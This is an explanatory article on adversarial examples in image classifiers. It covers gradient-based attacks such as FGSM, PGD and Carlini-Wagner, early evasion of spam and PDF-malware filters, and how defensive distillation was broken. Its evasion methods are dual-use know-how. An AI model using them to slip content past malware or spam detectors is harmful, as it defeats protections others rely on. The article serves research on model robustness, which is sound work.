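# Adversarial Examples in Computer Vision and Why Attacks Became the Main Test of Model Brittleness

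## What an adversarial example is and how an attack finds one

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In computer vision, the input is an image, and the model is usually a classifier, a program that sorts images into a fixed set of categories. The change can be too faint for a person to see. *Adversarial Robustness*, a tutorial by Mądry and Kolter, shows a photograph that a classifier labels "pig" with 91% confidence. When a pattern that looks like static is multiplied by 0.005 and added to the photograph, the classifier labels it "airliner" with 99% confidence.

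An attack is a procedure that finds such an input. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the first attacks to work on spam filters in 2004, ten years before the subject became popular in image recognition. In a talk with the same title, Biggio (2025) said that progress after twenty years was small and that reliable evaluation was still difficult.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives several reasons to study attacks. A real opponent may want to slip a malicious file past a malware filter. Attacks also show how far machines are from matching human abilities, since a classifier that beats humans on ordinary images can do no better than random guessing on adversarial ones. Finally, an attack looks for the worst case, which random testing tends to miss. If a system fails once in a billion trials, a million random trials have less than a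 0.1% chance of finding a failure. This search for the worst case made attacks a test of brittleness, the tendency of a model that does well on ordinary images to fail on slightly different ones.

### How a classifier turns pixels into a label

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers. A grey image of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 numbers, each between 0 for black and 1 for white. A colour image has three numbers per pixel. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes a classifier as a function that takes this list and returns one score for each class. The raw scores are called logits. A last step, the softmax, turns them into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, which people read as probabilities. The label is the class with the highest probability. The scores an image gets depend on the function's parameters, or weights, which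 are set during training and normally stay fixed afterwards.

The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the output is, given the correct label. A common choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct class. For the pig at 91%, the loss is 0.09. Once "airliner" has 99%, "pig" can have at most 1%, so the loss is at least 4.6.

The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each adjustable number. Each slope is the rate at which the loss changes when that number increases slightly and the others stay fixed. Back-propagation computes these slopes by working backwards through the network's layers with the chain rule of calculus, as *Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) explains. In training, the computer uses the slopes for the weights to move each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the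 loss, and repeats this over many images.

An attack applies the same calculation to the pixels, holding the weights fixed and changing the image in the direction that raises the loss. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) describe this method in their lecture notes, *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, and argue that the result should not be surprising. Ordinary training lowers the average loss over images like those in the training set, without accounting for the worst image near each one. Adversarial training changes this objective by training the model on adversarial examples generated against it as it learns.

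### Two ways to state the problem

Write x for the image, y for its correct label and δ for the list of changes to the pixels. An attacker can fix a limit and do as much damage as possible inside it:

maximise loss(x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here ‖δ‖ is a norm, a measure of the size of the change, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest size allowed. Or the attacker can insist on a wrong label and keep the change as small as possible:

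minimise ‖δ‖ over all δ for which the label of x + δ differs from y

Either way, every pixel must stay between 0 and 1.

The smallest-change version gives a distance for each image, which is more informative than the budget version's pass or fail at one value of ε. If an image's smallest harmful change has size 0.02, the image is safe at every budget below 0.02. But the smallest-change version is harder to solve directly, because the label jumps from one class to another and so has no useful slope for an attack to follow. Carlini and Wagner explain that Szegedy and colleagues, who first reported adversarial examples in deep networks, instead minimised a weighted sum, c‖δ‖² plus the loss for a wrong label of their choosing, and searched for the value of c that gave the smallest change. Chan's (2020) lecture slides list a weighted version of this kind as a third form, equivalent to the other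 two. An attack that aims at one particular wrong label is called targeted, while an untargeted attack counts any error as a success.

Research on images mostly uses three norms. L∞ is the largest change to any pixel, so a budget of 0.03 lets the attacker change every pixel by up to 0.03. L2 is the straight-line distance over all pixels, and L0 is the number of pixels changed. Most digital images store 256 levels of brightness, and many papers give ε on that scale, so ε = 8 means 8/255, or about 0.03. In one extreme case, Carlini and Wagner fooled Inception v3, a network for the thousand-class ImageNet task, by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, a step of 1/255.

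No norm matches human vision well. A slight rotation changes many pixel values and hardly bothers a viewer, yet it falls outside a small L∞ or L2 budget. Using a budget also assumes that no change within it alters what the picture shows; otherwise the "wrong" label might be correct. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm budgets are a poor model of real opponents. They still defend using these budgets because a model that fails under such a narrow limit will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones, although success under the narrow limit does not imply success under the others.

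### A worked example with four pixels

A linear classifier multiplies each pixel in an image by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. In this example, it labels the image A if the score is positive and B if it is negative. The image has four pixels, all at 0.5, and the weights are 2, −1, 3 and −2. The score is 0.5 × (2 − 1 + 3 − 2) = 1.0, so the label is A.

An attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.15 wants to make the score negative. The score is a weighted sum of the pixels, so its slope with respect to each pixel is that pixel's weight. The attacker therefore lowers the score most by shifting every pixel by the full 0.15 against the sign of its weight.

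| Pixel | Weight | Before | After | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.35 | −0.30 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.50 | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.35 | −0.45 |
| 4 | −2 | 0.50 | 0.65 | −0.30 |

The score falls by 1.2, to −0.2, and the label changes to B. No other change within the budget lowers the score further. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave this argument for linear models in general and based the fast gradient sign method on it.

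If each pixel instead shifts by the same 0.15 in a direction chosen by coin toss, the effects tend to cancel. The average change in the score is 0, with a standard deviation of 0.15 × √(4 + 1 + 9 + 4), or about 0.64. Only one of the sixteen possible sign patterns, the attacker's, flips the label.

The smallest-change problem also has an exact solution here. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) show in *DeepFool* that, for a linear classifier, the size of the smallest change is the distance from the image to the boundary between the classes. In L2, that distance is the score divided by the Euclidean length of the weight vector, 1.0/√18, or about 0.24. In L∞, it is the score divided by the sum of the absolute weights, 1.0/8 = 0.125, so the budget of 0.15 was a little more than the attacker needed.

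A shift of 0.125 on every pixel would be easy to see, but a much smaller shift is enough when the image has more pixels. Suppose it has 10,000 pixels, with weights of the same sizes as before and a score that is still 1.0. The absolute weights now add up to 20,000, so a shift of 0.00005 per pixel brings the score to zero. Coin-toss shifts would have to be about 0.005, more than ninety times as large, before their typical effect reached 1.0. For a given shift size, the attacker's effect grows in proportion to the number of pixels, while the typical random effect grows only with the square root of that number.

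This arithmetic assumes that the score stays at 1.0 as the image grows. If the score rose in proportion to the number of pixels, the attacker would still need to change each pixel by 0.125. The linear argument therefore needs support from real data, and Goodfellow and colleagues supplied some. They trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s in 784-pixel images. It misclassified 1.6% of clean images and 99% of images shifted by 0.25 per pixel. That is a large shift, but the digits are almost pure black and white, and people can still read them afterward.

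Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved a more general result for L2. If an image has d pixel values, noise in a random direction must be about √d times as large as the smallest adversarial change before it alters the label. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, √d is about 388. The proof covers linear classifiers and classifiers whose boundary between classes curves only gently, and the deep networks in their experiments fitted the prediction closely. They also found that in a linear model, an attacker who searches only a random 1% of the dimensions can still alter the label with a change about ten times the smallest possible size. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) reports the same √d gap between random and worst-case changes for a deep network on ImageNet.

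Deep networks are not linear, and no formula gives the best attack on one. But they are often nearly linear over short distances, so an attacker can compute the slopes, take a step, and compute them again from the new position. DeepFool uses this method to look for the smallest change that crosses the boundary. At each point, it treats the network as linear and moves to where the boundary would be if it were. PGD (projected gradient descent) is the standard attack for a fixed budget. It takes repeated small gradient steps, and if a step exceeds the budget, it brings the change back within the limit before taking the next one.

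### What the attacker knows and can touch

A claim that a model is robust means little without a threat model, which specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can change. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights. A black-box attacker has no access to the parameters but may be able to submit images and see the model's outputs. In a transfer attack, the attacker makes adversarial examples for a substitute model and tries them on the target, where they often work too. Biggio and Roli add that even a black-box attacker knows quite a lot. For example, anyone attacking an animal classifier knows that it takes pixels as input and was trained on pictures of animals.

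Carlini and colleagues nevertheless want defences to be tested against white-box attacks. They cite Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule of cryptography from 1883 that a system's designer should assume the opponent knows how it works. The same rule leads to adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs for a particular defence, knowing how it works.

An adversarial example leaves the trained model unchanged, unlike data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the model by tampering with its training data. Adversarial changes also differ from ordinary noise, such as the grain of a camera sensor, because they are fitted to the model.

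### What a successful or a failed attack proves

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly under every change the budget allows. Testers usually can't compute robust accuracy exactly for a large network because there are far too many allowed changes to check, so they run attacks and count the images that the model still labels correctly.

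A successful attack proves that the model can be fooled on that image, since anyone can feed it the altered version and see the wrong label. A failed attack doesn't prove that no adversarial example exists within the budget, because the attack may have stopped too early or started from a bad place. Locus Lab (2019) warns in a tutorial notebook that poor settings alone can make a useless defence look successful. Some failures are caused by bugs, and Biggio mentions faulty versions of PGD in widely used software libraries. The share of images the model still classifies correctly after an attack is therefore an upper bound on its robust accuracy.

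Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, found cases where almost the whole of a reported figure disappeared. One defence for ImageNet passed each image through a denoising network before classifying it. With changes of at most 2/255 per pixel, it kept 75% accuracy under the kind of attack its designers had used and 0% under a stronger one. (Uesato and colleagues write of a lower bound on risk, meaning the expected loss under the worst allowed change. It is the same bound seen from the other side.)

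A weak attack can also overstate how much an image must change to fool a network. On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network of the time, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found adversarial changes with an average L2 size of 0.19% of the image's own. The one-step sign method gave 4.7%, about 25 times as much. Part of the gap arises because the comparison used L2, while the sign method suits L∞. Still, a tester with only the one-step method would have thought the network much sturdier than it was. The choice of attack has since become a research subject, and Biggio describes a 2025 benchmark that covered more than 100 attack implementations.

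A defence can also make an attack fail. In gradient masking, the model's gradients mislead or stall the attack even though adversarial examples still exist. The model passes the test on these images, but an attacker who finds another method can still create adversarial versions of them.

Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that no change within a given size alters the model's answer. In *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, Wong and Kolter (2017) build a region that contains every internal state the allowed changes can produce in a network and is simple enough for a computer to check completely. If the whole region gives the right label, the image is safe from those changes. The method catches every adversarial example within the allowed size, but it may also flag harmless images, because the region can include states that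 no real input produces. The share of images that are correctly labelled and pass the check is a lower bound on robust accuracy.

Suppose a model labels 90 of 100 test images correctly, an attack makes it mislabel 40 of those 90, and a certificate proves that 20 are robust. Clean accuracy is then 90%, and robust accuracy is between 20% and 50%. Further attacks can only lower the upper bound, because an image counts as broken once any attack succeeds on it, while better proofs can only raise the lower bound.

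Carlini and colleagues point out that certificates guarantee robustness only for a specific set of images. They add that in 2019 the best defences without proofs often had estimated robustness orders of magnitude greater than anyone could certify, though those estimates came from attacks. In a 2025 talk, Biggio still described certification as feasible only in simple cases, and said that most evaluations relied on gradient-based attacks.

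## The discovery, from spam filters to ImageNet (2004 to 2014)

The first adversarial examples were emails. In 2004 the usual spam filter was naive Bayes, a linear classifier. It gives each word a weight based on how much more often it appears in spam than in ordinary mail, adds up the weights in a message, and blocks the message if the total passes a threshold. Spammers had already learned to pad their messages with words common in ordinary mail. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) formulated this tactic as a mathematical problem.

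Dalvi and colleagues described a game between a filter and a spammer. Every change to a message costs the spammer something, and getting the message through earns a fixed reward. The spammer therefore wants the lowest-cost set of changes that brings the total below the threshold, which they named the "minimum cost camouflage". This is the smallest-change problem again, with a cost in place of a norm. Suppose a message is 3.0 over the threshold, and three words typical of ordinary mail have weights of −1.4, −1.0 and −0.7. Adding all three words puts the message 0.1 under the threshold.

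Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 2,412 genuine messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The filter missed 94 of the unaltered spam messages. It missed all 481 when the spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, and 408 when the spammer could only swap words for synonyms.

In the same paper, Dalvi and colleagues built a second filter as a defence, which expected the padding and identified messages that were probably camouflaged spam. It missed only 93 of the padded messages. But the padding was still designed to evade the old filter, so the test was not an adaptive attack. When the simulated spammer and the filter took turns responding to each other, they never reached a stable state. Words that spammers overused in one round stopped making a message look legitimate, dropped out of use, and became useful again a round later.

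The simulated spammer also knew every weight in the filter. Lowd and Meek thought this unrealistic, and in 2005 they asked how much an outsider could find out. In *Adversarial Learning*, they studied how to reverse-engineer a linear classifier. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, they then attacked two filters trained on almost half a million Hotmail messages. One used naive Bayes, and the other used maximum entropy, which is also linear but learns its weights differently.

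An attacker who cannot query the filter can pick words that are common in news articles and rare in spam. Random dictionary words backfired, because spam was already full of them. An attacker who can send test messages starts with one blocked message and one accepted message, and changes the accepted one a word at a time until the filter blocks it. This produces a message that only just counts as spam. The attacker then adds one dictionary word to it at a time, and any word that gets it through is a good word. A longer search finds the best ones. The table gives the number of added words that got half of the blocked spam through, with the number of test messages in brackets.

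| Attack | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| No test messages | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First good words found | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Best good words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

On ordinary mail, the maximum entropy filter let through 31% less spam than naive Bayes. But it was much weaker when attackers could probe the filters with test messages, because it gave a few words very large weights. Testing only accuracy on ordinary mail would therefore have favored the filter that was more vulnerable to attack. Retraining on padded messages restored both filters to roughly their old performance, but only until spammers found new words. Lowd and Meek wrote that they "assume (and hope!)" that filters can retrain faster than spammers can find new words.

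### Gradients against curved boundaries

These attacks depend on the filter being linear. A linear filter gives each word the same weight in every message, so one list of good words works in all of them. In a nonlinear classifier, the effect of one change depends on the rest of the input, so researchers could reasonably hope that evasion would be hard.

Šrndić and Laskov reported evidence for that hope in 2013. They had built a detector that recognises malicious PDF files by their structure. Their strongest attack got 50% of malicious files past a linear version of the detector, but only 0.025% past a nonlinear version, a support vector machine (SVM) with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel. This SVM scores a file by its similarity to files from the training set, so the boundary between safe and malicious files can curve. They attributed the difference in results to the nonlinearity, but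 had no rigorous explanation.

Both men helped overturn the claim that same year by co-writing *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013, posted online in 2017). Its attack needs only a classifier whose score has a gradient. The attack follows the gradient in small steps and stays within a fixed distance of the original input. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a survey of attacks on PDF detectors, identifies this method as projected gradient descent, known as PGD in later work on images.

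Biggio and colleagues first demonstrated the attack on images. They took a handwritten 3 from MNIST, a collection of 28 by 28 pixel digits, and altered it until an SVM classified it as a 7. The total change was at most 5,000 grey levels, an average of about 6 per pixel on a scale of 256. The SVM was linear, and they called the demonstration a toy example. The nonlinear classifiers they attacked were PDF malware detectors, which counted how often each of about 100 keywords occurred in a file. Removing a keyword can break the file, so the attacker could only add keywords.

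Adding 5 to 10 keywords was almost always enough to evade a linear SVM. The RBF SVM was harder to evade, and neural networks seemed far more robust than either, partly because their scores were almost flat far from the boundary. The slopes there were close to zero, so the attack stopped after a few steps. Biggio and colleagues added a second term to the objective, which moved the file towards regions where legitimate files were common. This gave the attack a direction to follow across the flat regions, and many more files then got past the networks. The flat scores were an early case of gradient masking, which became a well-known problem in image recognition some years later, although here no defence had been designed to cause it.

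The attack also worked nearly as well for an attacker without a copy of the detector, who trained a substitute on 100 files labelled by the real detector and designed the attack against that substitute. Biggio and colleagues used different file features from Šrndić and Laskov, so they did not re-test the 0.025% figure, but they did refute the general idea that a nonlinear boundary is enough protection.

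### Ostriches

In December 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, mostly at Google and New York University, came to the subject by trying to understand what deep networks learn. At the time, researchers often interpreted a single unit by collecting the images that activated it most and looking for a common theme. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy and colleagues did the same for random combinations of units and found equally convincing themes. They concluded that individual units are no more meaningful than random combinations.

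Szegedy and colleagues' second question was how stable a network's classification is when an image changes slightly. A network that does well on new photographs would seem to have learned to ignore tiny changes. To check, they looked for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label of their choosing. They used box-constrained L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that estimates a function's curvature from its recent gradients. The box constraint limits the pixel values.

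The optimiser minimised a weighted sum of the change to the image and the loss, with the constant c setting the weight on the change. If c is too high, the label stays the same, and if it is too low, the image changes more than necessary, so Szegedy and colleagues searched for the value at which the label only just changed. With a convex loss, this would give the smallest change that alters the label. Deep networks have non-convex losses, so the method finds a small change that may not be the smallest.

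The best-known examples come from AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet competition. Szegedy and colleagues altered photographs of a school bus, a dog and other subjects so that AlexNet labelled every one of them "ostrich". The altered photographs look the same as the originals to a person. The average change was about 0.0065 per pixel, less than two of the 256 brightness levels.

Random noise was far less effective than adversarial changes. On MNIST, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hard for people to read, yet the classifier still got 51% of them right. The adversarial changes had an L2 norm of about 1.7, compared with about 28 for the noise. The small size of the adversarial changes is more striking than the 0% accuracy, because the search continued on each image until it found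 an error.

### How well the examples transferred

Szegedy and colleagues also tested each altered image on models other than the one it was made for. The results in the paper's tables were mixed, although it is often remembered as showing that adversarial examples transfer freely.

They first compared six MNIST models with different designs, trained on the same data. Transfer between different models ranged from 2% to 87%. The high rates were for simple linear models, some of which also made many errors on clean digits. Two similar neural networks, with 100 and 200 units per layer, had transfer rates of 6.6% in one direction and 20.3% in the other.

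They then split the training set in half. Networks A and B had different designs and were trained on the first half. Network C had the same design as A and was trained on the second. The table shows the share of altered images that each network misclassified.

| Images made for | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Network B | 6.3% | 100% | 5.1% |
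| Network C | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
| None (random noise of similar size) | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |

Transfer rates across the two halves were between 5.1% and 8.2%, compared with 2.2% to 2.6% for noise, so the effect was real but modest. When Szegedy and colleagues enlarged the same changes to a standard deviation of 0.1, the transfer rates rose to between 22% and 50%. A change that only just crosses one network's boundary can easily fall short of another's, but a longer step in the same direction often crosses both.

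None of this explained why the examples existed. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that they occupy pockets of very low probability, so ordinary test images would almost never land in one. Yet the pockets would be scattered so finely that one lies near almost every image, much as there is a rational number near every real number. Other architectures have long since replaced AlexNet, but the weakness was not limited to it. The ImageNet networks that Carlini and Wagner attacked in 2016 were also vulnerable, and researchers were still comparing attacks on newer models in 2025.

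### One step along the gradient

Goodfellow and Szegedy, who had both worked on that paper, joined Shlens a year later to propose a simpler explanation and a much cheaper attack. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues computes the gradient of the loss once and moves every pixel by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

δ = ε × sign(gradient of the loss with respect to x)

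L-BFGS runs the network many times for each image. The sign method needs only one forward and one backward pass, which made it fast enough to use during training (a later section covers adversarial training).

The paper's first figure became the standard illustration of adversarial examples. GoogLeNet labels a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. Shifting each pixel by 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can store, changes the label to "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

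On MNIST, with ε = 0.25, a linear softmax classifier misclassified 99.9% of the altered digits. A maxout network, one of the strongest designs then available, misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15% at ε = 0.1. The sign method takes less computation than the method of Szegedy and colleagues, but its changes to the MNIST digits are about four times as large per pixel.

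Goodfellow and colleagues argued that one crude step works because networks are too linear. Designers choose components that behave almost linearly because such components are easier to train, and in a linear model many tiny changes add up. If the weights of the four-pixel classifier repeat over an image of d pixels, shifting each pixel by ε in the direction opposite to its weight's sign moves the score by 2εd, while shifting each pixel up or down by ε at random typically moves it by about 2.12ε√d. The table uses ε = 0.01.

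| Pixel values (d) | Attacker's effect | Typical random effect | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 1.9 |
| 784 (an MNIST digit) | 15.7 | 0.59 | 26 |
| 150,528 (a colour photograph, 224 by 224) | 3,011 | 8.2 | 366 |

This explains why adversarial changes and noise have such different effects. If direction is what matters, adversarial examples should fill broad regions rather than scattered pockets, and moving far enough in roughly the right direction should produce one. Goodfellow and colleagues checked this by moving a digit steadily along the sign direction and plotting the network's scores. The scores rose and fell in nearly straight lines, and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of ε.

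The same account offers a reason why adversarial examples transfer between models. Networks trained on the same task may all come to resemble the same linear classifier, and so be vulnerable to the same perturbations. Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial examples for a maxout network and tested them on two other models. When the maxout network and a linear softmax classifier were both wrong, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. For the maxout network and a network of RBF units, which respond only to inputs close to a stored pattern, the figure was 54.3%. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that linearity did not explain all the shared errors.

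They also tested rival explanations. One was that each network had its own quirks, which averaging several networks should have removed, but an ensemble of twelve still misclassified 91.1% of adversarial examples. A generative model, which learns what digits look like as well as how to classify them, misclassified 97.5%.

The RBF network did best, although it still mislabelled 55.4% of the altered digits. Its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%. Some of that resistance may have been due to the attack, which was designed for nearly linear models. RBF units have almost no slope far from their stored patterns, and a similar lack of slope had already stalled Biggio and colleagues' attack on PDF detectors.

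### Objections to the linear explanation

Tanay and Griffin's *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) describes the linear explanation as "currently generally accepted" but disputes it. One objection concerns the four-pixel arithmetic. A larger image gives the attacker more pixels to change, but the attacker gains nothing if the clean score grows at the same rate. Tanay and Griffin also showed that some linear classifiers have no troubling adversarial examples. They argue that these arise when a boundary separates the training images correctly but tilts so that it runs very close to them.

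The objection is valid but limited. High dimension lets tiny changes add up, but whether they overwhelm the score depends on what the classifier has learned. They did overwhelm it on Goodfellow and colleagues' images of 3s and 7s, though the changes were visible.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tests the other half of the argument, that deep networks behave linearly near an image. Many networks compute functions made of linear pieces joined at bends, and the paper's method finds every bend along a straight line through the input space. It found that an image and its fast-gradient version lie on different pieces, whereas the strict linear account predicts that they lie on the same one. It also found significantly more bends in the attack's direction than in a random one, and the paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear explanation.

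That rules out the literal version of the linear explanation. A looser version is still possible, because a line with many slight bends can rise steadily, as the scores in Goodfellow and colleagues' plots did. But the bends matter to an attacker. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, a 2018 survey, reports an error rate of about 63% to 69% for the sign method on ImageNet, so about a third of the images were still classified correctly. DeepFool, which recomputes the slopes as it goes, needed far smaller changes on GoogLeNet. If networks were linear over these distances, recomputing the slopes would not have helped. Linearity explains well why an attack that takes little compute often works, but it doesn't predict well how small the smallest change is. It also takes the weights as given, and later researchers looked for the cause in the data, in patterns that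 help a classifier but mean nothing to people.

### Who was first

The name "adversarial examples" comes from Szegedy and colleagues, and many people date the subject from their paper. *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers* (2014), slides from a reading group at Carnegie Mellon University, describes it as "the first paper on what have come to be called 'adversarial examples'". Biggio and Roli call the idea that the field began there the primary misconception about it, and argue that the vision researchers were rediscovering what others already knew. They point to the spam papers, a 2007 workshop on machine learning in adversarial environments, and a series on security and AI that held its tenth meeting in 2017.

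Biggio has a stake in this as lead author of the 2013 attack, but the record largely supports him. The padded emails of 2004 fit the definition of an adversarial example exactly. By the end of 2013, security researchers had stated both the smallest-change and the fixed-budget problems, used gradients to attack nonlinear models, and used substitute models to attack classifiers. They also routinely specified what the attacker knows. Vision researchers took little notice of this work in their papers, and Goodfellow and colleagues cited nothing on spam or malware.

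The result from Szegedy and colleagues was surprising because the changes that made a classifier see ostriches were invisible to people, and the classifier was of the kind that had just transformed image recognition. Spammers' tricks had been less surprising, since anyone could see the twenty words added to disguise an advertisement. Szegedy and colleagues also measured how attacks transferred between models that shared no training images, and Goodfellow and colleagues then introduced an attack that anyone could run in a single step. Vision researchers were slower to take up security researchers' doubts about defences. Lowd and Meek had complained in 2005 that Dalvi and colleagues tested their improved filter only against a spammer who did not know about it, and the same criticism would later discredit a long series of defences for image classifiers.

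## Defensive distillation and the attack that defeated it

*Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) presented a defence that reduced the success rate of one attack on handwritten digits from 95.89% to 0.45%. It required no change to the network's design and had little effect on clean accuracy. Eight months later, Carlini and Wagner made small changes to the same attack, and it succeeded on 96.4% of images. The defence had only made the gradients the attack relied on too small for the computer to represent, and the adversarial examples still existed.

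### Training a network on another network's answers

Distillation began as a way to compress networks. Hinton and colleagues trained a large network, then trained a smaller one to reproduce its output probabilities. These probabilities carry more information than plain labels. For a badly written 7, the large network might give 0.6 to "7" and 0.4 to "1", so the small network learns that the two digits look alike.

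The method uses a softmax with an extra setting, the temperature T:

probability of class i = exp(zᵢ / T) ÷ (the sum of exp(zⱼ / T) over all classes j)

Here z stands for the raw scores, and an ordinary softmax has T = 1. A higher temperature brings the probabilities closer together without changing their order. For raw scores of 4, 2 and 0, the probabilities are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016 at T = 1, and 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30 at T = 20.

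Defensive distillation uses two networks of the same size, because the aim is robustness rather than compression. It has four steps:

1. Train the first network on the ordinary labels, with the softmax at a high temperature such as 20.
2. Run this network on the training images at the same temperature and record its probabilities, known as soft labels.
3. Train a second network of the same design on the soft labels, again at the high temperature.
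4. Discard the first network and run the second one at temperature 1.

Papernot and colleagues expected the soft labels to discourage overconfidence, so that the second network's output would change more gradually around each image. They also showed that, for fixed raw scores, a higher temperature makes the probabilities less sensitive to small changes in the pixels. Although the finished network runs at temperature 1, they argued that training had already built the lower sensitivity into its weights. They acknowledged that this argument needed further formal analysis.

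### The original test

The test used a saliency-map attack that most of the same team had developed. The attack is designed to change as few pixels as possible. It calculates how much changing each pixel would raise the output for the target class and lower the others, sets the most useful pixels to a fixed extreme value, and repeats. It stops when the label changes or when it has altered 112 values, or 14% of the pixels in an MNIST digit. Papernot and colleagues ran it on 100 test images from each dataset, targeting each of the nine wrong labels for every image. The table shows the share of these 900 attempts per dataset that succeeded.

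| Training temperature | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

With distillation at temperature 20, clean accuracy fell from 99.51% to 99.05% on MNIST and rose from 80.95% to 81.39% on CIFAR-10. Papernot and colleagues also measured the slopes that the attack relied on. The average slope was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for only 8 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images without distillation, compared with 7,908 at temperature 100. They took this as evidence that the network had become smoother.

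They cautioned that other attacks might still work, including L-BFGS and the fast gradient sign method. But they wrote that the defence would not start an arms race, because they considered existing attacks already close to optimal against any model and saw no clear way for an attacker to exploit knowing that a network was distilled. In July 2016, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that the defence also resisted the fast gradient sign method.

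### Slopes that round to zero

During training, the softmax divides every raw score by the temperature T, so the network learns raw scores about T times as large in order to give confident answers. Carlini and Wagner confirmed this on MNIST in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016). The absolute values of the raw scores added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in one distilled at temperature 100. After training, the temperature is set back to 1, so the softmax no longer scales down these large scores.

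Suppose training at temperature 20 leaves two raw scores 200 apart. During training, the softmax divides this gap by 20 to get 10, and the smaller probability is about e⁻¹⁰, or 0.00005. At temperature 1, the gap stays 200, and the smaller probability is about e⁻²⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁸⁷. The smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can store is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds the smaller probability to 0 and the larger one to 1.

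With two classes, the slope of a probability p with respect to the gap between the logits is p(1 − p), which is 0 when p is exactly 0 or 1. By the chain rule, the slope for every pixel includes this factor, so it is also 0 and the attack has no direction to follow. Papernot and colleagues had used 32-bit precision because it ran faster on graphics processors.

Changing the temperature at test time does not affect the label the network gives any image, because dividing all the raw scores by the same number leaves the highest one highest. So an attacker can divide the scores by T, recover usable slopes, and find adversarial examples that also fool the network at temperature 1.

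Carlini and Wagner did this with the saliency-map attack and also simplified its rule for choosing pixels, which let them search single pixels instead of pairs. At temperature 100, the modified attack reached its target for 96.4% of images and changed 36.4 pixels on average, compared with 86% and 45 pixels on an ordinary network. They warned that this comparison was not entirely fair, because they had tuned the attack for distilled networks, but it showed no benefit from distillation.

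The original version of the saliency-map attack computes its gradients from the raw scores, so rounding doesn't affect it. It still fails on distilled networks because it gives a rise from −100 to −90 in an unlikely class the same weight as an equal change in the leading class, even though the first has almost no effect on the probabilities. Distillation enlarges these irrelevant changes, which causes the attack to reject pixels that would have worked.

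Dividing the scores by T did not make the fast gradient sign method work, and Carlini and Wagner wrote that they could not explain why.

### Building a stronger attack

The repaired attack was specific to distillation. A month later, Carlini and Wagner published a general one, which works on distilled and ordinary networks without modification. It starts from the smallest-change problem with a target label t, and replaces the condition on the label with a function f that is zero or negative exactly when the label is t:

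minimise ‖δ‖² + c × f(x + δ)

This resembles the method of Szegedy and colleagues, except that the constant c now multiplies the loss instead of the size of the change. Carlini and Wagner tried seven choices of f and settled on a margin between raw scores:

f(x′) = max(highest raw score of any other class − raw score of t, −κ)

If the highest other score is 12 and the target's score is 5, f is 7. With κ = 0, f falls to 0 when the two scores are equal and stays there if the target's score rises further. After that, only the size of the change affects the objective. The 2019 review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* identifies this as the advantage over cross-entropy, which continues to decrease as confidence grows, even after the label has changed. With a larger κ, the attack continues until the target's score leads by κ, which produces what Carlini and Wagner call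 a high-confidence adversarial example.

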